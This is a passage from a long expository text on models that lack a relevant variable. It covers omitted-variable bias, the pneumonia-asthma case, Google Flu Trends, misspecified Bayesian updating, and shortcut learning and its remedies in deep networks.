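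The model that kept cells separate came much closer to the best prediction when one column out of ten or twenty mattered, but the two models did about equally well when all the columns mattered. This fits Ng's analysis. When every column matters, the best rule compares rows only through a sum over all their columns, and rotation does not change that sum. Zhao and colleagues prove that no rule of this type is optimal when some columns are irrelevant. They do not claim that a deeper network that merges rows could never learn to do better, and their controlled tasks involved only weighted sums of at most twenty columns.

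Watanabe's theorem also bears on how these models arrive at an answer. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN v2 takes a weighted vote of the labelled rows, while TabICL v2 picks the answer whose typical example is nearest to the new row. Both methods predict from similarity, so they work only if the earlier layers have already determined which differences between rows matter.

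Which columns are relevant depends on the task as well as the table. A company may use the same customer records to predict late payment and the right size of delivery van. Selecting columns is harder in databases with many linked tables, where a program called an encoder often condenses the linked records before the model uses them. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026) reports that an encoder that ignores the particular dataset can't, in general, filter out the uninformative columns. It suggests a simpler encoder that needs no training, keeps the columns separate and leaves the selection to the foundation model.

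### Long lists and missing columns

A long list is therefore a sensible precaution. If a fact has even a small chance of mattering, a program like Winnow can include it as a candidate with few extra mistakes. Dreyfus's machine could keep the second cousin's job as a dogcatcher on its form and learn to ignore it. Someone would still have to collect the value for every race, and a learner without the right bias would need far more races. A language model can also judge a column by its name, which none of the methods described here do.

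Kohavi and John state that selection chooses from existing columns and constructs no new ones. Littlestone's combinations are a partial exception, but each is a function of columns already in the table. Suppose the depot's list has no column for "alive", and no other column carries the same information. A box of live crickets and a box of toy crickets may then have identical records, like the cup-fetching trips that differed only in the cupboard door. If the two kinds of box keep arriving in turn, the program makes a mistake on every pair for as long as it runs. The limit of 61 mistakes no longer applies, and 999,000 further columns would not restore it if none of them distinguished the boxes. In a weighted sum, the weights on other columns may also include part of the missing column's effect, a distortion statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

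Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) saw a fundamental difficulty for the learning programs of their day. A program that states its rules in a fixed language can't learn a concept which that language can't describe. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed a framework in which the program would extend the language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest additions.

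## Models that lack a relevant variable, 1966 to 2026

A model that lacks a relevant variable still produces an answer, often a fairly accurate one. When the model is a weighted sum, a short calculation shows how the omission distorts the weights on the remaining variables.

### What happens to the other weights

Suppose an outcome y depends on two variables:

y = βx + γz + noise

The table has columns for x and y but none for z. Let δ be the slope of z on x, which is how much z changes on average when x goes up by one. Then z = δx + r, where r is the part of z that is unrelated to x. (These formulas leave out constants.) Substituting for z gives

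y = (β + γδ)x + (γr + noise)

Nothing in the second bracket is related to x, so as the number of rows grows, the fitted slope tends to β + γδ instead of β. The difference, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if z has no effect on y or does not vary with x.

The formula gives both weights on distance in the cup-fetching example, where β was 2 and γ, the effect of a shut door, was 6. In the six-row table, the door was shut on half the trips at every distance, so δ was zero and the weight was correct. With only the first and last rows, the door was open on the shorter trip and shut on the other, which was two metres longer, so δ was 0.5 and the weight was 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.

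The bias can also make a harmful factor look protective. In an invented hospital, asthma raises a pneumonia patient's risk of dying by 5 percentage points, and intensive care lowers it by 8. Doctors send 95% of asthmatic patients to intensive care but only 5% of the others.

| | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share in intensive care | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
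| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 5% | 11.6% |
| Asthma | 17% | 9% | 95% | 9.4% |

Among patients who receive the same care, asthma raises the risk by 5 points. Intensive care lowers the risk by 8 points, and asthma raises the chance of receiving it by 0.9. A model with no variable for care therefore estimates the effect of asthma as 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2 points, so asthma appears to lower the risk.

Collecting more records does not correct this. If the estimate comes out at −2.2 each time, the usual 95% error bars are:

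| Patients in each group | Range for the effect of asthma, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | −10.7 to 6.3 |
| 10,000 | −3.0 to −1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.3 to −2.1 |

The range from 100 patients is so wide that it includes the true effect of 5 points. The larger samples rule that value out.

### What the omission costs

When δ is zero, the only cost is extra noise, like the three-second errors in the six-row table.

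When δ is not zero, the model's estimate of the effect is wrong, but its predictions may still be good. In the invented hospital, 9.4% of asthmatic patients die, so the model's prediction for them is accurate as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. The prediction can become wrong when the hospital uses it to choose treatment. If the hospital sends asthmatic patients home because their predicted risk is low, they lose the intensive care that lowered their risk, and it rises to 17%.

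A model can also fail without anyone acting on its predictions. If the intensive care unit closes for repairs, the risk for asthmatic patients again rises to 17%, but the model still predicts 9.4%. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use, in a variable the model lacks. The patients' ages, temperatures and blood tests look the same as before, so a program that checks the inputs for unusual values will not detect the change.

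In this hospital, asthma leads to intensive care. In many other cases the missing variable influences both x and y, which makes it a confounder, but the formula for the bias is the same.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The invented hospital is a simplified version of a real case. In the 1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The database held more than 250 findings per patient. Clinical experts chose 46 that they knew or suspected were linked to death, including age, asthma, temperature and blood tests. None of the 46 recorded the treatment the patient later received.

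The models did well on 4,352 patients held back for testing. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. More data of the same kind would hardly have helped, since a neural network's error stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 training cases.

Every patient in the database had been in hospital, including those in the test set. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and said that the models would need a trial before doctors relied on them. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced the ideal data, but they ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

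The assumption failed for asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program in the project, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The paper gives no figures for this explanation, but it fits what doctors know about asthma.

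The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, a network gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived in 86% of such pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because nobody could tell from a network's weights what other similar patterns it contained. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but a person could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

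In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a different type of model to data from the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and a doctor could look at every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, which the earlier project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

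An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it. Without it, the model predicts the same risk for asthmatic patients as for similar patients without asthma, which is still too low for an asthmatic patient who stays at home. Redrawing it requires a number from outside the data. Even a column for intensive care would have helped only if the data had included enough asthmatic patients who didn't receive it to show what happens to them.

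Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, which the model predicts correctly.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched a service that estimated how much flu there was in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late, while Google had its search data within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the model. It has a single input:

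logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + noise

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches related to flu, and logit(P) is the logarithm of P/(1 − P).

A program selected which searches to count in Q by testing how well each of 50 million common queries, on its own, matched the CDC's figures in nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. It then added up the best-matching queries and checked the total against held-out data. The fit was best with the top 45, all of which concerned flu or related illnesses and remedies. Further down the list were queries about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Adding the 81st query, "oscar nominations", made the fit sharply worse. On 42 later weeks of data, the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures averaged 0.97.

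How often people search for "symptoms of bronchitis" depends on how many are ill, but also on the time of year, the news, and what the search engine shows them. The Google Flu Trends model had no variables for these other influences. Leaving them out did little harm as long as they followed the same pattern each year. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could produce false alerts.

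Google Flu Trends first failed seriously in the spring of 2009, when a new flu virus, H1N1, arrived outside the usual season and the model's estimates were far too low. At the national peak of the first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but the model's highest estimate was 1.5% (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint analysis by Google and the CDC, traced much of the error to searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis. These had made up almost half the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected for the level of illness. The season may also have contributed, since people who fall ill in summer may use different search terms. People with mild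 symptoms may have gone to the doctor more readily than usual, which would have raised the official figures.

Google released a new version in September 2009, with about 160 queries and data from the first wave. It matched that wave closely, as expected of a model trained on it. It later erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of visits, when the official figure was 6.1%.

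Google's own changes to its search engine may explain more of the overestimates than the alarming news coverage that many people blamed. The coverage that winter doesn't explain two years of overestimates. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as "fever" now returned possible diagnoses. Either change could prompt a person to make several flu-related searches instead of one, and the model treated every increase in these searches as an increase in illness. Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not test this explanation directly.

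### Gold bars in 2025

GDPNow, a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimates US economic growth before the official figures come out. On February 28, 2025, its estimate for the first quarter fell to −1.5%, from 2.3% a week earlier, mainly because imports jumped. Economists calculate GDP by adding up all spending and then subtracting imports, because some of the spending went on goods made abroad. But much of this jump was gold, which owners who expected tariffs were moving from foreign vaults to American ones (Pendered 2025, *GDPNow*). Nobody was consuming the gold, so subtracting it made the economy look weaker than it was.

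The model had no separate variable for gold, and one had never seemed necessary. Gold imports were normally between $1 billion and $4 billion a month, but they rose to $13.2 billion in December 2024 and $32.6 billion in January 2025. The first trade report for January included gold bars in the broad category "industrial supplies and materials", so the model received only the larger total. Higgins, who developed the model, writes in *The Switch* (2025) that he too had trouble finding the surge in the official data. But the press had reported it, and Swiss records showed gold exports to the United States of $17.2 billion in January, compared with less than $400 million a year earlier.

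On March 6, Higgins released a second version of the model that leaves gold out of imports and exports. Past accuracy could not have shown that this version was better, because the two gave almost identical estimates on February 26, just before the data with the surge arrived. By the end of April, they were far apart:

| | Growth in the first quarter, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | −2.7% |
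| Model with gold removed | −1.5% |
| First official estimate | −0.3% |

Accounting for gold halved the error. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins, 2025) attributes most of the remaining error to inventories, the goods that businesses hold in stock. Both versions of the model predicted that inventories would add 0.30 percentage points to growth, but the official figure was 2.25. Government statisticians had adjusted the official figure for the surge in imports, and the model's monthly data did not include that adjustment.

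### Bayesian updating without the right hypothesis

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and multiplies each probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence. It then rescales the results so they add up to one. Enough evidence will normally identify the true hypothesis if it is in the set, but a hypothesis outside the set has no probability to multiply.

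Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens then. As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem, belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

P(y) is the true probability of outcome y, Q(y) is the probability under the hypothesis, and the sum covers all outcomes.

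Suppose a robot pours boiling water into cups, and the 30% of cups with a hairline crack split. The robot has no variable for cracks. It considers only two hypotheses, that any cup splits with probability 10% or that any cup splits with probability 60%, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The divergence from the truth is 0.154 for the 10% hypothesis and 0.184 for the other. If exactly 30% of the cups split, its beliefs develop like this:

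| Cups filled | Cups split | Odds in favour of 10% over 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 12 trillion to 1 |

The robot becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis only because the alternative is much worse. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the least bad answer may not be meaningful or desirable. Someone who used the robot's answer to order replacements for the next 1,000 cups would buy 100 but need 300.

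Belief may never settle. Berk gave an example, and a fair coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the only hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads would be ordinary and would make the odds 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. If tails later led by 100, the reasoner would be equally confident of 25%.

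A much larger set of hypotheses does not necessarily help either. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models too flexible to describe with any finite number of parameters. Even if a flexible model includes the truth about the listed variables, it may answer the wrong question. A Bayesian program with the asthma data would correctly arrive at risks of 9.4% and 11.6%, but it still could not predict what happens to asthmatic patients at home.

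Slower learning sometimes gives better predictions. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), a learner that gives each new observation very little weight ends up near the best mixture of its hypotheses instead of the best single one. In the cup example, a weight of 0.6 on the 10% hypothesis and 0.4 on the 60% hypothesis predicts that 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30% of the cups will split, which is correct. The robot can now order the right number of replacement cups, but it still can't tell which cups to avoid.

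### Leaving room for the unknown

One remedy is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis, which the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all hypothesis. But updating requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the catch-all does not determine one, so someone has to choose it.

A reasonable choice of catch-all works well for the cups. If it starts with a probability of 5% and treats every rate of splitting from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its probability is above 99.9% after 30 of 100 cups have split. The robot has then learned that neither of its original hypotheses fits the data. But someone had to express "something else" as a rate of splitting, and the catch-all still doesn't include cracks as a variable. A catch-all also wouldn't have helped in the pneumonia case, because the patients died at the rates the model predicted.

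Other researchers ask how beliefs should change after awareness growth, when a person thinks of a possibility they had missed. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, in which the new possibility takes some probability from the old ones but leaves their ratios to one another unchanged. Suppose a robot finds a broken cup and gives a probability of 0.75 to someone having dropped it and 0.25 to an explosion. Then it learns that boiling water can also break cups. If it gives boiling water 0.6, a number the rule doesn't determine, the other two fall to 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

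The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not merely good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. This new explanation should make him doubt the affair more than the friendship, because a good friend would be likely to help plan a party. The example is convincing evidence that the rule does not always hold. The rule is more plausible when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, but judging whether it does is another relevance problem.

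Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect to discover something they cannot yet describe. Such a person might prefer a decision that is easy to reverse. The hospital could sensibly do this by sending a few low-risk patients home and telephoning them every day, but staff would still need another way to decide what to ask them.

### Looking for signs of a gap

A pattern in the errors is the easiest sign of a missing variable to check for. In the cup-fetching table, the predictions were alternately too long and too short. Random delays would rarely do that six times in a row, so it would be worth looking for something in the kitchen that alternates. In Google Flu Trends, too, one week's error helped to predict the next week's, and the size of the errors varied with the season. A model that combined Google's estimates with older CDC figures and Google's own recent errors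 cut the average error by more than half, without anyone having to identify the cause. However, a missing variable doesn't always leave a pattern. The pneumonia models were right on average about asthmatic patients, so their errors for this group would have looked like noise.

Statisticians also check a model by using it to generate artificial data and comparing those data with the real data. If the robot's 10% hypothesis were true, the chance of 30 or more cups in 100 splitting would be less than one in ten million. Bayesian updating had made this hypothesis almost certain by comparing it only with its rivals, but this check shows that it fits the data badly. The result depends, however, on what the statistician chooses to compare. A model that gives every cup a 30% chance of splitting would pass this check, although it is wrong about every cup.

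Some methods can detect a hidden cause from which variables are related and which are not. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who both worked on the 1997 pneumonia study, developed one of these methods with Richard Scheines and others. Suppose a kitchen keeps a record of four things:

- how much water is in the kettle
- how long the kettle takes to boil
- how thick the dish in the oven is
- how long the oven takes to cook it

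The amount of water affects how long the kettle takes, and the thickness of the dish affects how long the oven takes. The oven is also slow on days when the kettle is slow. The slow kettle can't be causing this, because the amount of water is unrelated to the oven's time. The slow oven can't be causing it either, because the thickness of the dish is unrelated to the kettle's time. Something unrecorded, such as a weak electricity supply, must therefore affect both.

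This inference assumes that no relationship is hidden by effects that cancel out, and with few records it is hard to tell a weak relationship from none. Often the relationships fit several explanations, and the method can't determine whether there is a hidden cause. It also would not have detected the problem with asthma, because intensive care was a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of both. Leaving out such a step creates no pattern that would reveal the omission.

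Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn a result. In the invented hospital, the fitted effect of asthma is −2.2 points, so the true effect is −2.2 − γδ, where γ is the effect of treatment on risk and δ is how much more likely asthmatic patients are to receive it. If treatment lowers risk by 8 points, the true effect would be zero when δ is 27.5 percentage points, since 0.275 × 8 = 2.2. A doctor who knows that almost all asthmatic patients go to intensive care can see that δ is probably larger than this, which would mean that asthma raises risk.

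The same kind of reasoning can also defend a result. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues considered whether a hidden trait, rather than smoking, might cause lung cancer and also lead people to smoke. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. They showed that a trait could explain this whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of one. The calculation gives how large a gap would have to be to matter, but people still have to judge from what they know about smokers, or about hospitals, whether a gap that large is likely.

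## Deep networks that build their own variables, 2012 to 2026

Utgoff and Mitchell wanted a learning program that could extend its own vocabulary. A deep neural network does this for variables that it can compute from its inputs. The designer supplies pixels or sound, and the network's layers turn them into new variables, called features. This approach became dominant in image recognition after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered such a network in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's top five predictions omitted the correct category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features designed by people.

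### How layers compute new variables

No weighted sum of the two switches could predict the staircase light until a person added a column called "both". A network with one intermediate unit, h, can compute that column itself:

```
h     = max(0, lower + upper − 1)
light = lower + upper − 2h
```

If both switches are up, h is 1 and the prediction is 0. Otherwise h is 0 and the prediction is the number of switches that are up. The weights and constants in these two lines are parameters, so training can find them without anyone having thought of "both switches are up" as a variable.

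A deep network has many layers of such units, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as input. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Buckner attributes the success of image networks largely to two operations, convolution and pooling, that alternate from layer to layer. Convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Pooling then keeps only the largest result in each neighbourhood. In the rows of pixels below, the filter subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right, and the network replaces negative results with zero.

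| | Brightness of six pixels | After the filter | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in the middle | 0 0 0 9 9 9 | 0 0 9 0 0 | 9 |
| Edge on the left | 0 9 9 9 9 9 | 9 0 0 0 0 | 9 |
| No edge | 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The pooled value records that a dark area meets a bright one somewhere in the row. Later layers combine edges into angles, and angles into shapes. Training sets the weights in the filters, but the designer decides to apply the same filter everywhere, and that choice is part of the network's inductive bias.

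The designer still chooses the sensors, the training data with their labels, and the error measure. No layer can recover information that the sensor did not record or that someone removed before training. Medical researchers, for instance, often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit existing networks, which erases some signs of disease. But the designer no longer lists the variables between the inputs and the answer. Training determines what each variable responds to and how much it affects the answer, and nobody writes down what any of them means.

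### Why training favours one feature

Suppose a program has to tell waterbirds (+1) from landbirds (−1), and the earlier layers already supply two features. The shape feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and it is always right. The background feature is +10 for water and −10 for land, and it matches the bird in 90% of the pictures. The prediction is

w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

and both weights start at zero. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how fast that change reduces the error. With squared error and weights of zero, this rate is proportional to the average of label × feature:

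- for shape, 1 × 1 = 1
- for background, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

If each step adds a hundredth of these amounts, the weights become 0.01 and 0.08. The background has eight times the weight and its values are ten times as large, so it has eighty times the influence on the output, 0.8 compared with 0.01. After one step the program is right about 90% of the pictures, but it gets every mismatched one wrong.

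Training on those mistakes gradually corrects the weights. At the same step size, the weight for shape overtakes the weight for background at about the 163rd step, and they eventually approach 1 and 0. But if the background had matched the bird in every training picture, the weights would settle near 0.01 for shape and 0.1 for background. The predictions would then be perfect, leaving no error to correct, and the background would keep a hundred times the influence of shape. The program would misclassify every waterbird it was later shown on land. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

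Dividing the background feature by ten would solve the problem, because the first step would then favour shape by 1 to 0.8. A designer can rescale a table's columns this way, but the features inside a network have no labels, and how strongly they vary depends on the network's layout and starting weights. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found a similar pattern in linear networks and in ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. Shortcut features predicted the label less well than the intended ones but were more available to the network. In the linear networks, they also contributed more to the output after training had converged, so training for longer does not reliably fix the problem.

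*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks relied less on shortcuts when training was noisier, for example when each step used fewer pictures. But it also reports that randomness in the data could keep a shortcut dominant.

### Hospitals, scanners and chest drains

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, which is how often a network scores an ill patient above a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

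It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The combined score was higher because the hospital helped predict the label. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so more than 90% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

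Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the image also gave it away. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

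This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
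|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the diagnosis, since little else differed between the training sets.

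Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of emergency patients.

Sometimes the shortcut is a treatment, as intensive care was in the tabular pneumonia model, but here the treatment is visible in the image. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance at diagnosing collapsed lungs fell on two public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Undiagnosed patients, who need the network most, are among those without drains.

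During the pandemic, dozens of studies presented networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington built a representative network and varied it slightly. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the hundreds of versions they audited performed worse on new datasets. The researchers concluded that these networks relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease (Allen School, 2021).

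Performance can also drop for other reasons. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set covered almost another year of the pandemic, during which the virus, the patients and their treatment changed.

### Stars, moons and random seeds

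*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, collects many such cases. In its simplest example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it called a star at the top left a moon because it had learned location rather than shape. Neither height nor left-right position predicts the answer alone, so the network had to combine them into a new variable, much as with the staircase light. The researchers wanted it to use shape, but test pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal that it was using location.

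Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, also from 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well in testing but behave differently in use. They illustrated this with an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day at the start and D is the average number of days a patient stays infectious. Here are two versions with invented figures:

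| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 31% |

Data from the first weeks fit both versions equally well, however many cases doctors record.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in networks. They trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated or low-contrast ones. Networks for detecting eye disease also performed similarly on ordinary tests but differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. In the bird example, training consistently produces networks that use the background, whereas here the features a network uses depend partly on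 chance. Testing each copy under new conditions can reveal the differences, but researchers first have to think of which conditions to test.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may never have learned what birds look like, or it may have learned this and given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto photographs of land or water. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 95% show a bird on its usual background. The researchers also trained networks on versions in which 50% or 100% of the pictures had the usual background, and tested all the networks on normal pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy for the worst-scoring group of pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

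| Training pictures that match | Worst group, normal pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks had learned to recognise the birds almost equally well in all three cases, but the background outweighed the birds' features in their predictions. To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues kept every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features. They fitted new weights on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. In the worked example, the background would then match the label half the time, so its average of label × feature would be zero and the first step would add weight only to shape. They also used the lasso penalty to drop irrelevant features.

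Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the common cases. A second dataset contained celebrity photographs, and the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1% of the pictures showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst group there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The bird networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned about birds. Another experiment used networks without this earlier training. Each picture had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in its top half and something harder, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks got every mismatched test picture wrong, but a new last layer could distinguish coats from dresses well. When the bottom half showed photographs of cars and trucks, a new last layer could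 distinguish them well only if the training data had included some mismatches.

Retraining only the last layer also changes some biases less than retraining the whole network does. When an object's outline conflicts with its surface texture, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on pictures whose original textures had been replaced raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

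*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies the method to medical data and finds that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group, but that the retrained networks remain susceptible to shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) suggests why. It compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data and finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network. Early layers mostly add the misleading feature, while later layers mostly lose the intended one, which a new last layer cannot restore.

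The method also requires someone to know what to balance. A hospital could balance its X-rays by scanner only after noticing that the scanner mattered. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out that networks may use features that people cannot see, and that heat maps of the parts of a picture that matter to a network are often unreliable. It proposes finding small regions that change the network's decision when altered, and adding the altered pictures to the training data. This can reveal an unexpected drain or token, but it is less suited to a clue spread across the whole picture, like the signs of which hospital took each of Zech's X-rays.

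### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not require anyone to name the shortcut. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features that call for the same final weights in all of them. In its practical form, training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ)² ]

Rₑ is the error in environment e. The slope is how fast that error changes when all the network's outputs grow by the same factor, so it is zero if the outputs already have the best size for that environment. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

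Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high. The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time in all the data. Its colour gave the right label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so no single weight on colour was best in both. In the test data, colour gave the right label only 10% of the time. A network trained the ordinary way relied on colour and labelled 17.1% of the test digits correctly. A network trained with the new method labelled 66.9% correctly, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

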